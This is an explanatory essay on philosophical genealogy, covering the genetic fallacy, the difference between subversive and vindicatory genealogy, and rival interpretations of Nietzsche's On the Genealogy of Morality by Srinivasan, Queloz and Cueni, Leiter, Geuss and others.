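# Subversive and Vindicatory Genealogy from Nietzsche to Bernard Williams

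## What a genealogy is and why its bearing on truth is disputed

In philosophy, a genealogy is an account of how a belief, value, concept or practice came about, or could have come about. Friedrich Nietzsche made the method famous with *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), in which he gave an unflattering history of Christian moral values to question their worth. Many philosophers have since treated genealogy as a way to attack ideas. Edward Craig, Bernard Williams and Matthieu Queloz have argued that it can also support an idea, because learning how we came by a concept or value sometimes gives us good reason to keep it. One objection to both uses is that where an idea came from is a separate question from whether it is any good.

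An everyday case illustrates the objection. Suppose a friend tells you not to wear a wedding ring because wedding rings originally symbolised the ankle chains that kept wives from running away. The example comes from a textbook on bad arguments by T. Edward Damer, and Prescott-Couch's *The value of our values* uses it to introduce the puzzle about Nietzsche. The history may well be invented, but the argument fails even if it is true. What a ring meant centuries ago does not settle what it means to a couple who exchange rings now, or how wearing one affects anybody. Your friend has left out the premise that needs evidence, which is that the old meaning still has some effect. If husbands still treated the ring as a mark of ownership, that would be a real reason not to wear it, but the reason would be how husbands behave today, and the history would only have prompted someone to look.

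### Three forms of genealogy

In *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, Queloz (2022) defines a genealogy as a narrative of how some cultural phenomenon "could have come about". He likes the phrase's vagueness because it lets the definition cover three quite different kinds of account.

Some genealogies are documented history. When an idea emerged recently enough to leave written records, a genealogist can trace it through them, as Quentin Skinner did with the concept of the state.

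Many of the ideas that interest philosophers are older than written records. The earliest societies that left records already had ways of speaking about knowledge, truth and obligation, so anyone tracing the origins of these ideas has to speculate about prehistory. The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart called such work "conjectural history", and his models were David Hume's *The Natural History of Religion* and Adam Smith's essay on the origin of languages.

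Finally, some genealogies are openly fictional. The genealogist describes a deliberately simplified human community, often called a state of nature, gives its members a few basic needs, and asks which practices they would develop. Queloz counts Hume, Rousseau, Craig and Williams among those who use this method. He compares it to the physicist's use of an ideal gas, whose particles are free of many of the forces that act on real ones. No such gas exists, but physicists learn about real gases by starting from it and adding complications later. A state-of-nature story can likewise reveal pressures that are plausibly present in any human community, and so explain why many different societies arrived at some version of the same idea. It can also show that a few familiar needs would be enough to lead people to a practice, in which case the real history, however messy, probably required no extraordinary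 foresight and no special faculty of moral or intellectual insight.

The way to refute one of these accounts depends on which kind it is. Archival evidence can refute a documented history. A conjecture about prehistory is harder to refute, which is a weakness, since several incompatible conjectures may fit the little evidence there is. Because an avowed fiction doesn't claim that its community existed, a critic has to show that real people lack the needs the author gave to the imaginary ones, or that those needs would not have produced the practice.

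### Truth, justification and worth

People who say that a history "undermines" an idea may mean that a belief is false, that those who hold it are not justified in doing so, or that a value or concept is not worth keeping. An argument can establish one of these claims without supporting the others at all.

An early Greek example shows how a genealogy can seem to weaken the justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false. The philosopher Xenophanes remarked that mortals imagine the gods with human clothes, voices and bodies, and that horses and cattle, if they could paint, would paint gods shaped like horses and cattle. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, reconstructs the implied history as the claim that the Greeks believe in human-looking gods only because the Greeks are human. Even if Xenophanes was right, the gods might still look human,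 since a belief born of vanity can happen to be true. But he seems to have damaged the Greeks' entitlement to their belief. They would have pictured the gods in human form whatever the gods were like, so the picture is no evidence about the gods. Srinivasan thinks this step is harder to defend than it looks, but the feeling that the believers have lost something is strong, even when one admits that nobody has shown them to be wrong.

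Prescott-Couch gives a more everyday case. A man believes that his grandfather stole from the church collection because his father told him so. He then learns that his father heard the story from an uncle, a notorious liar who resented his strict religious upbringing. The man should probably stop believing the story, but he should not conclude that his grandfather didn't steal, because a liar's testimony is poor evidence for or against the theft.

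Philosophers disagree about whether "humility is a virtue" can be true in the way that "the grandfather stole" can. Either way, one can ask whether humility is worth cultivating, and Nietzsche's stated aim was to ask this kind of question about morality as a whole. Origins sometimes bear directly on questions of value. Prescott-Couch observes that a painting by Picasso is worth more than a perfect replica purely because of who painted it, and a family heirloom is precious because of who owned it before. Similarly, many commands bind only if the person who issued them had the authority to do so. Someone who obeys a moral rule because God laid it down loses that reason if historians show that a group of resentful priests made it up. The rule might still be a good one, but it would need other support, which the believer may never have looked for.

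Concepts also need separate treatment, because a concept asserts nothing and so cannot be false. People who think in terms of chastity may have accurate beliefs about who is chaste, but they might still do better to think in other terms. Queloz's *Debunking Concepts* argues that concepts can be attacked in distinctive ways, which philosophers miss if they consider only whether beliefs are justified. Srinivasan asks the narrower question of whether concepts are apt, meaning that they pick out real divisions in the world. A sceptic might say that citizens of liberal democracies think in terms of equality and human rights only because they were brought up to. This criticism, if it is one, concerns the terms in which they think, and it would stand even if everything they said were true.

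### The genetic fallacy

Logicians call the mistake about the wedding ring the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" means "to do with origins". Srinivasan credits the term to a 1934 book by the American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who used it for two other errors. The first was to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time. Cohen and Nagel had in mind theorists who declared what "primitive" man must have done when he invented language or agreed to the first social contract. The second was to suppose that a history of a science or an institution can replace an analysis of its structure.

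The term "genetic fallacy" then took on more than one meaning. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, found that some logic textbooks apply it to any judgment of a belief based on its causes, favourable or not, while others apply it only to rejecting a belief on those grounds. Klement notes that the usual explanation, that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its merits, would rule out accepting a theory because a saint thought of it as well as dismissing one because a scoundrel did.

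Much of the fallacy's later authority came from a distinction that the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew four years after Cohen and Nagel's book. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he argued that the theory of knowledge should leave the description of actual thinking, which is vague and skips steps, to psychology. Philosophers should instead build an orderly chain of reasoning that leads from the same starting point to the same conclusion and would justify it. His example was a mathematician, who finds a theorem in one way and publishes the demonstration in another. He called the finding the "context of discovery" and the reasoned presentation the "context of justification", and assigned only the latter to philosophy. Schiemann, in *Inductive Justification and Discovery*, traces the idea back to Kant, but Reichenbach's wording caught on. By the 1960s, Wesley Salmon could define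 the genetic fallacy as treating items from the context of discovery as though they belonged to the context of justification (quoted in Ward 2010, *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*).

Reichenbach had personal experience of people who judged theories by their authors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after Hitler came to power the work of Reichenbach's circle in Berlin and its counterpart in Vienna was labelled "Jewish philosophy". The Nazis counted Reichenbach as a Jew, and he lost his university post and his work in radio. In 1933 he moved to Istanbul, where he wrote the book. The philosopher Ronald Giere, quoted by Ward, has suggested that the distinction served partly to deny that a scientist's being Jewish could have any bearing on the validity of a hypothesis. Srinivasan takes the same view of Reichenbach's motives.

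Giere offered this as a suggestion, and other scholars emphasize other motives. Howard, in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, argues that Reichenbach's target was Otto Neurath, a socialist member of the Vienna Circle who held that social and political values do and should help us choose between theories when the evidence leaves a choice. Schiemann thinks the chief motive was to secure the philosophy of science as a discipline in its own right. Reichenbach could have had all of these motives. Srinivasan adds, drily, that if Reichenbach was correct, the story of why he drew the distinction has no philosophical interest. She has a point, because learning that a persecuted man had urgent reasons to separate theories from their authors gives nobody a reason to think the separation either mistaken or sound.

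Few philosophers now defend the strong claim that a belief's origins never bear on its truth. Ward borrows a counterexample from Larry Wright in which a clunking noise both causes a driver to believe that the car needs servicing and is the driver's evidence for that belief. Perception in general works this way. Klement argues that if I believe the cat is on the mat because I am looking at it in good light from a few feet away, the way I came by the belief is an excellent reason to think it true.

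The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He reports that Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and that the tobacco industry later used this fact to argue against bans elsewhere. The argument was worthless because there is overwhelming evidence, independent of anything the Nazis believed, that smoking is harmful. Suppose instead that a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions. The CIA may still be listening, but his word was your only evidence, and it is worth very little now that you know what produced it. Boudry concludes that the problem is the concept of the genetic fallacy itself.

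His own examples support a weaker claim. The tobacco industry did reason badly, and "genetic fallacy" is a fair name for what it did. But the two cases together show that such reasoning is bad only when the origin is irrelevant to the question. The genetic fallacy is therefore better defined as the mistake of judging a claim true, false, justified or unjustified from irrelevant facts about its origin. Much of Reichenbach's distinction survives this change. As Ward explains, following Harvey Siegel, when the cause of a belief does bear on its standing, that is because someone has established separately that causes of this sort are good or bad evidence. The driver, for example, has to know something about engines to learn anything from the clunk. A genealogist who wants to draw a conclusion from a history therefore needs an argument connecting the two, which the history alone cannot supply.

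### Subversive and vindicatory genealogies

A genealogy is subversive if it gives people reason to doubt or abandon what it explains. Xenophanes' remark about the gods is an example, provided that a belief does lose its justification if it arose from vanity. Srinivasan calls such accounts "critical" and Williams called them "shameful". Many other writers use the term "debunking" for arguing that people should doubt a belief or value because of how it came about.

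A vindicatory genealogy gives people reason to keep what it explains, or to be more confident in it. Srinivasan's simplest case is her own belief, as she delivers her paper, that she is in a lecture hall. She believes this because she can see the hall and can recognise a lecture hall, and anyone who learns this has more reason to agree with her. She also cites Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, who told stories about how the state arose in order to justify the political arrangements they favoured. Those stories are easier to attack, since original contracts were among the things Cohen and Nagel complained of. A defender can reply that the contract is a model and not a report about early humans. That answers the complaint about dates, but the defender must still explain why an agreement that nobody made should count in favour of an existing state.

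Not every genealogy fits one of these descriptions. In *On possibilising genealogy*, Lorenzini (2020) observes that philosophers have so far used the method mainly to reassure people about their ideas or to make them anxious. A more recent typology, whose abstract appeared in Foucault News (2024), distinguishes "problematizing" from debunking, because a genealogist can lead people to examine something they had taken for granted without arguing that it is mistaken.

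Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which uses a genealogy to defend the value of truth, popularised the word "vindicatory". In a review of Queloz's *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Kail (2021) gives Williams's book much of the credit for bringing genealogy into the mainstream of English-language philosophy. He recalls that in the mid-1990s philosophers in that tradition would have associated the word "genealogy" with Nietzsche, Michel Foucault and subversion.

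## How Nietzsche uses history to question the value of morality

Nietzsche trained as a philologist, a scholar of ancient languages and texts. His first publication in the field was about Theognis, a Greek poet who spoke for the aristocrats of Megara. Prescott-Couch quotes Nietzsche's complaint from 1878 that a lack of historical sense was the original failing of all philosophers. Nietzsche thought they had mistaken the morality of modern Europe for morality as such, and so had never asked how people came to have it or what it was good for. He takes up both questions in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, whose three essays range from ancient aristocrats to the scientists of his own day.

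### Good, bad and evil

Nietzsche begins the first essay by rejecting a theory put forward by Paul Rée, a former friend. Rée had argued in 1877 that people originally praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them. In time they forgot the reason but kept up the praise, and unselfishness came to seem good in itself. Nietzsche calls this the "English" kind of hypothesis, although Rée was German. He thinks that aristocrats, not the beneficiaries of kindness, first used the word "good", and that they used it to describe themselves. He also finds the forgetting implausible, because kindness never stopped being useful and people would have seen its usefulness every day.

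Nietzsche draws his evidence about the aristocrats from the history of words. He argues that in several languages, words for "good" descend from words for high rank, and words for "bad" from words for common people. German *schlecht* ("bad") was once the same word as *schlicht* ("plain"), and he dates the change in meaning to around the Thirty Years War. He traces Latin *bonus* to an older word for a warrior, though he concedes that he may have the derivation wrong. He cites Theognis as evidence that Greek nobles called themselves "the truthful" to distinguish themselves from common people, whom they considered liars.

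Among these nobles, "good" came first and meant people like themselves, who were strong, healthy and well-born. "Bad" was an afterthought for everyone beneath them, and carried more pity than hatred. The people beneath them could not hit back. Nietzsche uses the French word *ressentiment* for the hatred that builds up in people who cannot act on it. The slaves' revolt in morality, as he calls it, begins when *ressentiment* "itself turns creative and gives birth to values". The powerless, led by priests, started from their enemy, whom they called evil, and then defined the good man as his opposite. So the "evil" man of the new morality is the "good" man of the old one, as seen by people who hated him. Timidity now counted as humility, and people unable to take revenge said they had chosen to forgive.

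Nietzsche illustrates this with lambs who decide that birds of prey are evil and that whoever least resembles one is good. He finds the lambs' dislike natural, but thinks they go wrong in blaming the birds, as if behind each bird stood a neutral self that could have chosen to be a lamb. The same belief in a freely choosing self lets weak people take credit for their weakness.

Nietzsche attributes the revolt to the Jews, whom he calls a priestly people, and treats Christianity as its heir. He mixes this with speculation about blond conquerors and dark-haired natives that is worthless as history. He opposed the anti-Semites of his time, and in the second essay he cites them as an example of *ressentiment*, but the racial language is part of his original argument.

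Nietzsche's psychology of the slaves also has problems. Millgram (2007), in *Who Was Nietzsche's Genealogist?*, takes up a question from the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner. The slaves console themselves with the thought that their masters will burn in hell, but if they made hell up, they should know it is imaginary, and imaginary revenge is not very satisfying. Brian Leiter, a prominent commentator on Nietzsche, answers that people can invent things unconsciously or deceive themselves. Millgram replies that in Nietzsche's terms this means forgetting something the moment one has thought of it, and Nietzsche has just ridiculed Rée for relying on forgetting.

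The two cases of forgetting differ. Daily life reminds people that kindness is useful, but it would not remind the slaves' grandchildren who had first described hell, so they could sincerely believe a story their grandparents had half made up. The masters' belief is harder to explain. Millgram notes that they considered the slaves dishonest and had never seen any evidence of hell. Nietzsche says little about how they came to accept a morality that condemned them.

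### Debt and bad conscience

The second essay is about guilt. Nietzsche starts from the ability to make promises, which he thinks should surprise us more than it does. He sees forgetting as a healthy power that keeps the mind clear, and someone who makes a promise has to suspend it and still want later what he wants now. In Nietzsche's account, early societies taught people to do this by hurting them. He lists old German punishments, including breaking on the wheel and boiling in oil, and says they finally helped people remember five or six prohibitions.

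Millgram objects that pain could not have given people a memory, because a creature with no memory would not remember the pain. This objection seems answerable, because Nietzsche wants to explain what he calls the will's memory, the ability to hold on to an intention. Pain might have developed this ability in animals that already had a simpler kind of memory, the kind that lets a dog learn from pain even though it cannot promise anything.

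German has nearly the same word for guilt (*Schuld*) and debts (*Schulden*), and Nietzsche argues that the moral idea grew out of the commercial one. A debtor who failed to pay might forfeit part of his body, and early laws set out in detail what each limb was worth. Nietzsche thinks creditors accepted pain in place of money because people enjoyed inflicting it, above all creditors of low standing, who got to feel for once like masters. He thinks the idea that offenders deserve punishment because they could have acted otherwise, which now seems the obvious basis of punishment, came very late.

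Nietzsche hypothesizes that the guilty conscience, which he calls bad conscience, began when bands of conquerors forced roaming populations into the first states. People there could no longer hunt, raid and fight as they had. With no outlet, the instincts behind these activities turned inward, and people began to persecute themselves. Nietzsche thinks punishment mostly makes people harder and more careful, so it does not explain the guilty conscience.

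In Nietzsche's account, religion intensified the bad conscience. Tribes had long believed that they owed a debt to their founders, and as a tribe grew more powerful, it imagined its founders as more powerful too, until they became gods. The Christian God was the greatest so far and produced the greatest feeling of debt. Christians came to think that they could never repay it, and then that God had sacrificed himself to pay it for them.

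Nietzsche calls bad conscience an illness, but in the sense that pregnancy is an illness, and he credits it with the depth of the human soul and perhaps the idea of beauty. He also connects it to the previous essay by arguing that only people who had learned to enjoy hurting themselves could have come to admire selflessness.

### The ascetic ideal

In the third essay Nietzsche asks why so many people have admired self-denial. He calls an ideal ascetic if it treats poverty, humility and chastity as the best way to live. He suspects that philosophers liked this ideal because it gave them peace to think. Priests used it to govern people who were suffering. Someone in pain looks for someone to blame, and the priest tells him that he himself is to blame. The sufferer's *ressentiment* then turns inward, so it harms him more and his neighbours less.

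The ascetic ideal also met a need. Nietzsche had remarked in the second essay that people object less to suffering than to suffering that has no point. The priest told them that they were paying for their guilt, which gave their suffering a point that no other ideal had supplied. Nietzsche thinks that giving up belief in God does not free anyone from the ascetic ideal. A scientist who will sacrifice every comforting belief to the truth is still practising self-denial, and has probably never asked what truth is worth. Nietzsche counts himself among the people in this position.

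Apart from the etymologies and some old laws, Nietzsche's essays contain little documented history, and much of the second essay is set before written records. Yet his preface promises to replace English guesswork with what he calls grey, meaning whatever can be documented and confirmed. Millgram calls the result a Just So story and suggests that Nietzsche deliberately made his narrator absent-minded to show how intellectuals think. This suggestion is ingenious, but it would excuse almost any mistake in the book. A more cautious view is that Nietzsche presented a conjectural history as a documented one.

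### Revaluation and refutation

Most of Nietzsche's statements about his aims suggest that he was not trying to refute Christian morality when he traced it to hatred, cruelty and sickness. But the statement that sounds most decisive, "what business is it of mine to refute!" in section 4 of the preface, is about Rée's book, and Nietzsche does not mention refuting morality there. He explains that he had mentioned passages from the book in an earlier work without trying to refute them, because he preferred to replace an improbable hypothesis with a more probable one, or sometimes one error with another.

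Sections 5 and 6 of the preface are better evidence. In section 5, Nietzsche writes that hypotheses about the origin of morality concerned him only as one of many means of finding out what morality is worth. He especially wanted to know the worth of compassion and self-sacrifice, which his "great teacher" Arthur Schopenhauer had placed above all other values. In section 6 he makes the demand general: "the value of these values should itself, for once, be examined". He says everyone has assumed that the good man does more than the evil man for the future of humanity, and asks what would follow if the reverse were true. He called this project the revaluation of values. Even if people agreed completely that compassion is a virtue, Nietzsche would still want to know what it does to those who practise it.

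In *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, Queloz and Cueni (2019) collect other passages in which Nietzsche separates the question of morality's origin from the question of its value. The most important is section 345 of *The Gay Science*, from a part of the book he published in the same year as the *Genealogy*. He complains there that even the subtler historians of morality expose a people's foolish opinions about its morality and then think they have criticised the morality itself. A morality could have grown out of an error, he writes, but realising this "would not so much as touch the problem of its value". He compares morality to a medicine, which may help a patient whose ideas about medicine are nonsense.

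His notebooks contain similar remarks. In about 1885 he wrote that inquiry into the origin of our evaluations is "in no way identical with a critique ...", though he allowed in the same note that discovering a shameful origin makes a thing feel less valuable and puts people in a critical mood. Elsewhere he says that people who confuse the two are already relying on the moral judgment that anything with an immoral origin is worth little. In 1884 he compared moral valuations to a regime that took power by deceit and violence, and whose value now lies in its being a regime. Nietzsche did not publish these notes, so they could not outweigh a clear statement in a book, but they agree with section 345.

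One published statement seems to conflict with them. In *Daybreak* (1881), published six years before the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche headed section 95 with the claim that historical refutation is the definitive kind. He writes that atheists used to attack the proofs of God's existence one by one, and could never be sure that nobody would think of a better proof. Now, he says, they can explain how people came to believe in God and why the belief became so important to them, so they no longer need to prove that there is no God.

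Nietzsche need not have changed his mind between the two books, because section 95 concerns a belief about what exists. He can consistently hold that history disposes of God but leaves the worth of compassion undecided. Even about God, he claims only that history makes a disproof unnecessary, not that it provides one. The two subjects are harder to separate for a believer. In *Twilight of the Idols*, as Queloz and Cueni point out, Nietzsche says that Christian morality stands or falls with belief in God. If he is right, a history that ends the belief also removes many people's reason for accepting the morality. They would still not know whether that morality had been good for them, which is what *The Gay Science* requires a critic to find out.

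Nietzsche does argue elsewhere that morality rests on falsehoods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics* lists free will, conscious choice and responsibility among the ideas he attacks, and the passage about the lambs is one of those attacks. But that passage is an argument about what an agent is, and its strength does not depend on how people came to believe in free will.

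### Origins and present purposes

In section 12 of the second essay, Nietzsche argues that how a thing came into existence is entirely separate from what people now use it for, and he considers this the most important principle for any kind of history. Whoever gains power over an institution, he argues, gives it a new purpose, and each new purpose obscures the previous one. He says that people nevertheless tend to assume that a thing arose for the use they see in it, as they once assumed that hands exist in order to grasp.

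Nietzsche's example is punishment. Rée believed its purpose had always been deterrence. Nietzsche distinguishes between the procedure, a fairly stable sequence of things done to a person, and the meaning people attach to it, which keeps changing. He thinks the procedure is older than its use as punishment. He lists eleven purposes it has served since then, including stopping an offender from doing more harm, compensating a creditor, frightening onlookers, mocking a defeated enemy, improving the offender's memory and buying off a victim's revenge, and he says the list is incomplete. He thinks these purposes have now fused, so nobody can say exactly why we punish, and he concludes that "only something which has no history can be defined".

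Nietzsche explains these changes by the will to power, a drive to dominate and reshape that he finds in all living things. The example does not depend on that theory, only on the fact that different people at different times have had different reasons for locking someone up.

The principle limits what Nietzsche can conclude from his own book. Even if punishment was once a festive display of cruelty, a modern court need not be cruel. Similarly, a morality that resentful people invented may have changed since, and strong, contented people may now be kind for reasons other than resentment.

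History can still help someone understand the present. Nietzsche says that the various meanings of punishment had not yet fused at earlier stages, and that we can see them change places. Suppose a person notices that she wants a criminal to suffer even when it will deter nobody. She could learn from this history that repayment and public enjoyment were once distinct parts of punishment. This would give her some idea of what to look for in her own motives, though she would still have to examine them herself.

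### What the history contributes

If a morality's origins do not settle what it is worth, or even what it now does, Nietzsche must have had some other reason for writing three essays about them. He says in section 6 of the preface that a critique of moral values requires knowledge of the conditions in which they grew up and changed, but he does not say why. Commentators have proposed different explanations.

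Many read the *Genealogy* as preparation for a valuation that Nietzsche meant to carry out later. In his autobiography, *Ecce Homo*, he himself called its essays preliminary studies for a revaluation of values. On this view the book resembles a patient's medical history, which a doctor needs before she can recommend anything. Nietzsche invites the comparison in a note at the end of the first essay, where he asks physiologists and doctors to help study moral codes. He insists that anyone who asks about a code's value must also ask "value for what?", since a code that helps a people survive for as long as possible may be no use for producing a stronger type of person. Leiter, who reads the book as an attempt to free exceptional people from a morality that stifles them, adds that a morality's origins are evidence of its effects. People tend to adopt a morality that serves their interests, so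 if the weak devised this one to restrain the strong, it may well still restrain them.

This reading fits best with what Nietzsche says about his purpose. However, Leiter's addition needs something to connect the past to the present, for the reason Nietzsche gives in his discussion of punishment. The book's tone of disgust is also odd for a preparatory study. In one scene of the first essay, a visitor to the workshop where people manufacture ideals has to hold his nose because the place stinks of lies.

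Srinivasan answers the worry about past and present by arguing that a genealogy explains why an idea survived and spread as well as how it was invented, and so can show what the idea does today. She thinks Nietzsche cared little whether moral beliefs are true. He wanted to know what they do, and he concluded that they tame people capable of greatness. She also finds a practical lesson in the workshop scene. The slaves changed the world by redescribing it, using a technique known to ancient teachers of rhetoric, that of renaming a vice as the nearest virtue. If people once changed their values this way, others could do so again, and Nietzsche hoped that the strong would.

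This requires showing that morality lasted partly because it harms exceptional people, not just that it harms them. Srinivasan acknowledges that where nobody intended an effect, some process of selection has to take the place of intention. It is hard to say what that process would be in a society. Nietzsche says much more about how the slaves' morality began than about what has sustained it for two thousand years. Perhaps it lasted because ordinary people found it useful to have patient and kind neighbours. A reader could also accept Nietzsche's whole account and still think that restraining his "higher men" was one of the better things morality had done.

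According to Raymond Geuss, the criticism lies in a conflict between the history of Christian values and what Christians believe about that history. A Christian thinks his values come from a loving God. If he learns they came from hatred, he will lose confidence in them by his own standards, so Nietzsche does not have to supply any others. This reading would fit Nietzsche's other criticisms, many of which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, depend on psychological diagnoses that expose people's false ideas about themselves. His notebooks also support it. In the note about regimes that Queloz and Cueni quote, Nietzsche makes an exception for valuations whose force depends on a belief about their origin. These would lose their force if people discovered the belief was mistaken, and Christian morality looks like a plausible example.

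Some people hold Christian values without such a belief. Nietzsche criticised the novelist George Eliot for keeping Christian morality after giving up God, and a reader like her could accept the first essay without contradicting anything she believed. A devout reader might reply that God can work through resentful people. Queloz and Cueni object more broadly that the conflict arises only for people who assume that high values must have high origins, and that this assumption would discredit every value, leaving only nihilism.

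On Peter Kail's reading, as Srinivasan reports it, Nietzsche casts doubt on whether our moral beliefs and concepts capture moral reality at all. Hatred and frustration are poor guides to what is good, so learning that our moral beliefs came from them gives us reason to trust those beliefs less, just as we should trust a family story less after learning that a liar started it. This reading gives the history a clear purpose, which the preparatory reading does not quite do. It also depends heavily on the history's being true, at least in outline, because imagining a disreputable source for a belief does not make the belief unreliable. Srinivasan doubts that Nietzsche had this aim, since Nietzsche associates a fascination with error with the English psychologists he was trying to get away from. Section 345 of *The Gay Science* would also still apply, because showing that a moral belief came from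 an unreliable source does not yet establish anything about what the morality is worth.

Gaps in the evidence are least damaging to Christopher Janaway's reading, because a story can affect people without being accurate. Janaway thinks Nietzsche is trying to stir the reader's feelings. If feelings such as pity and shame hold our values in place, we have to disturb those feelings before we can examine the values, and a calm treatise would not do that. This explains Nietzsche's insults, his references to bad smells, and his long quotation from Tertullian, an early Christian writer, who looks forward to watching his persecutors burn.

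Queloz and Cueni object that Nietzsche meant to offer a reasoned critique, and that changing how people feel is not the same as giving them a reason. They have a point, since an equally gifted writer could presumably make readers recoil from the nobles. But a feeling can also be evidence. A reader who is shocked by Tertullian, and then notices that he would like to see Tertullian punished, has some evidence in himself for Nietzsche's suggestion that people still take pleasure in cruelty under more respectable names.

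Paul Loeb disagrees with nearly everyone about what Nietzsche would have counted as a mistake. As Queloz and Cueni summarise his view, Nietzsche does condemn Christian values for their base origins, and he is entitled to, because his own values are aristocratic. Aristocrats judge people by their birth, so they see a low origin as a defect in its own right. The first essay supports this reading, since Nietzsche insists there that "good" once meant well-born and plainly regrets that it no longer does. Loeb could even accept the notebook remark about immoral origins, because an aristocrat, unlike a moralist, might object only to vulgar origins.

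Section 345 is more awkward for Loeb, because Nietzsche says there without qualification that a morality's value does not depend on whether it grew out of an error. An error is not quite the same as a low birth, so the passage does not settle the matter. But Nietzsche also admires much that came from people he looks down on. He says that priests made human beings interesting for the first time, and that history would have been stupid without the intelligence of the powerless. If he thought a base origin was enough to condemn something, he should have condemned that intelligence too. Loeb's reading would also leave Nietzsche with little to say to readers who do not already rank people by birth.

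## Whether low origins discredit a value

Loeb reads Nietzsche as sharing the aristocrat's habit of thinking less of anything with low origins. Queloz and Cueni argue that Nietzsche was attacking this habit. They think it was common among his readers, both atheist and Christian, and that he expected it to leave them with no values.

### From Christian values to all values

Queloz and Cueni begin with the kind of argument that Geuss finds in the *Genealogy*, in which believers lose confidence in their values by their own standards. They set it out roughly as follows:

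1. Certain values have a certain kind of origin, such as hatred.
2. The people who hold these values think the values have authority for reasons that could not be true if they had that origin.
3. People in this position should question their values.

If all three premises are true, Christians should question Christian values. An argument of this form does not commit the genetic fallacy, because its second premise connects the values' origin to their authority.

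Interpreters have proposed origins other than ancient hatred. Some think Nietzsche is exposing present motives, since a person who praises humility today may still do so out of resentment. Others think he is showing that values are tools for satisfying needs, or that they are historical accidents.

Queloz and Cueni call this local debunking, because it concerns only particular values, and they argue that it cannot stay local. A value's origin in usefulness troubles people only if they assume that moral reasons never derive from practical ones. Similarly, an origin in accident troubles those who assume that luck has no part in morality, and an origin in hatred troubles those who assume that good things have good sources. These assumptions concern what anything must be like to count as a value, so an atheist who cares about equality or scientific honesty could make all of them.

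The argument then works just as well for all our values as for the Christian ones, provided that they all have embarrassing origins. Nietzsche thought they did. In the second essay of the *Genealogy* he exclaims at "how much blood and horror there is at the base" of good things. Queloz and Cueni suggest the part slavery played in the birth of philosophy as an example. They stress that Nietzsche is describing how such origins look to his contemporaries, since he says in the same essay that people were once not ashamed of their cruelty.

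Probably not every value has cruelty in its past. Parents' care for their children is older than our species, and it did not need cruelty to arise. But the global argument does not depend on cruelty. Parental care began as an animal instinct, and that origin is enough to embarrass anyone who thinks morality must be free of animal instincts.

A similar problem arises in recent moral philosophy. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, dismisses some of his opponents' moral intuitions as products of evolution or a Christian upbringing. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that evolution also explains why we care about other people at all and why we think pain is bad, and utilitarians need both. His argument concerns whether evolution leads people to moral truths, rather than whether it is a lowly origin. But Singer, like Nietzsche's debunker, wants to discredit some values and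 has no obvious place to stop.

### The demand for pure origins

Queloz and Cueni call the assumption behind all this the ascetic conception of values, the demand that whatever people value highly must have a high origin, free of any connection with chance, animal urges, human needs, self-interest or struggles for power. This demand logically implies that a thing without a high origin does not have a high value.

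In *Beyond Good and Evil*, published a year before the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche imitates philosophers who think that a generous act could not come out of selfishness, or truth out of error, so the most valuable things must come from somewhere outside this "transitory, seductive, illusory, paltry world". Queloz and Cueni take him to be explaining why philosophers invented such places, including Plato's realm of forms. Queloz discusses a milder example from Kant. John Locke had traced metaphysics, the supposed queen of the sciences, back to common experience. Kant replied that Locke had its origin wrong, but he conceded that its claims would have been suspicious if Locke had been right.

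Suppose justice began as a bargain between two villages that stole each other's goats. Neither could win, so they agreed to return stolen animals and pay for any losses. Their descendants came to care about fairness for its own sake, and extended it to people too weak to steal from anybody. Many people would find this history encouraging, but someone who demands pure origins would think it discredits justice, because it traces justice to fear of the neighbours.

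Someone who thinks low origins discredit justice would object to any other natural explanation of it too. If justice grew out of sympathy, it came from an instinct we may share with apes. If children learn it from their parents, it is a product of training, and if a particular legal code happened to spread it, it is a product of luck. The genealogist cannot answer this objection by finding a nicer history, because any history of justice is a history of human beings. Queloz quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar's remark that origins can defame only because they can also glorify. People who took no pride in the supposedly noble origins of justice would lose nothing on learning that its origins were low.

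### Three stages of atheism

Queloz and Cueni describe three ways of responding to the loss of belief in God. They admit that Nietzsche does not use this scheme himself, but it makes his position easier to follow.

An atheist at stage one, such as Nietzsche's example George Eliot, stops believing in God but keeps Christian morality more or less as it was. At stage two, the atheist realises that her values were supposed to have an origin only God could provide. Since nothing has such an origin, she concludes that nothing has value, which is what Queloz and Cueni mean by nihilism. At stage three, she asks why a value should need such an origin and stops requiring one.

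The nihilist at stage two still agrees with the believer about what a value would have to be, and disagrees only about whether there are any. Queloz and Cueni compare her to someone who says that if God does not exist, everything is permitted, which assumes the religious idea that only God could forbid anything. She also resembles a visitor who believes that only gold coins are money, finds that all the coins in town are copper, and concludes that nobody there can buy bread.

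This diagnosis does not show that the nihilist is wrong. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, notes that someone accused of lingering religion can easily turn the accusation back on the accuser by replying that the supposed connection with religion is itself the religious assumption. Also, if Queloz and Cueni treated the demand for pure origins as suspect because it came from Christian asceticism, they would be discrediting an idea by its ancestry, which is the inference they want people to stop making.

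They also argue that modern people are in trouble because they are committed to truthfulness but demand that values have pure origins, which values do not have. Modern people investigate where their values came from because they are committed to truthfulness, and their demand for pure origins then requires them to reject what they find.

People who find that their values have low origins could give up truthfulness and invent a better past. Queloz and Cueni cite the historian Fritz Stern's account of nationalist writers who made up an ancient German unity to console themselves for the loss of their values. One of them, Arthur Moeller van den Bruck, published *The Third Reich* in 1923 and claimed Nietzsche as an ally. Nietzsche criticised some kinds of devotion to truth but did not want people to live by lies. Since nobody can change where values came from either, the remaining option is to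 give up the demand for pure origins. Keeping it would lead to nihilism, which Queloz and Cueni say people should avoid no matter what.

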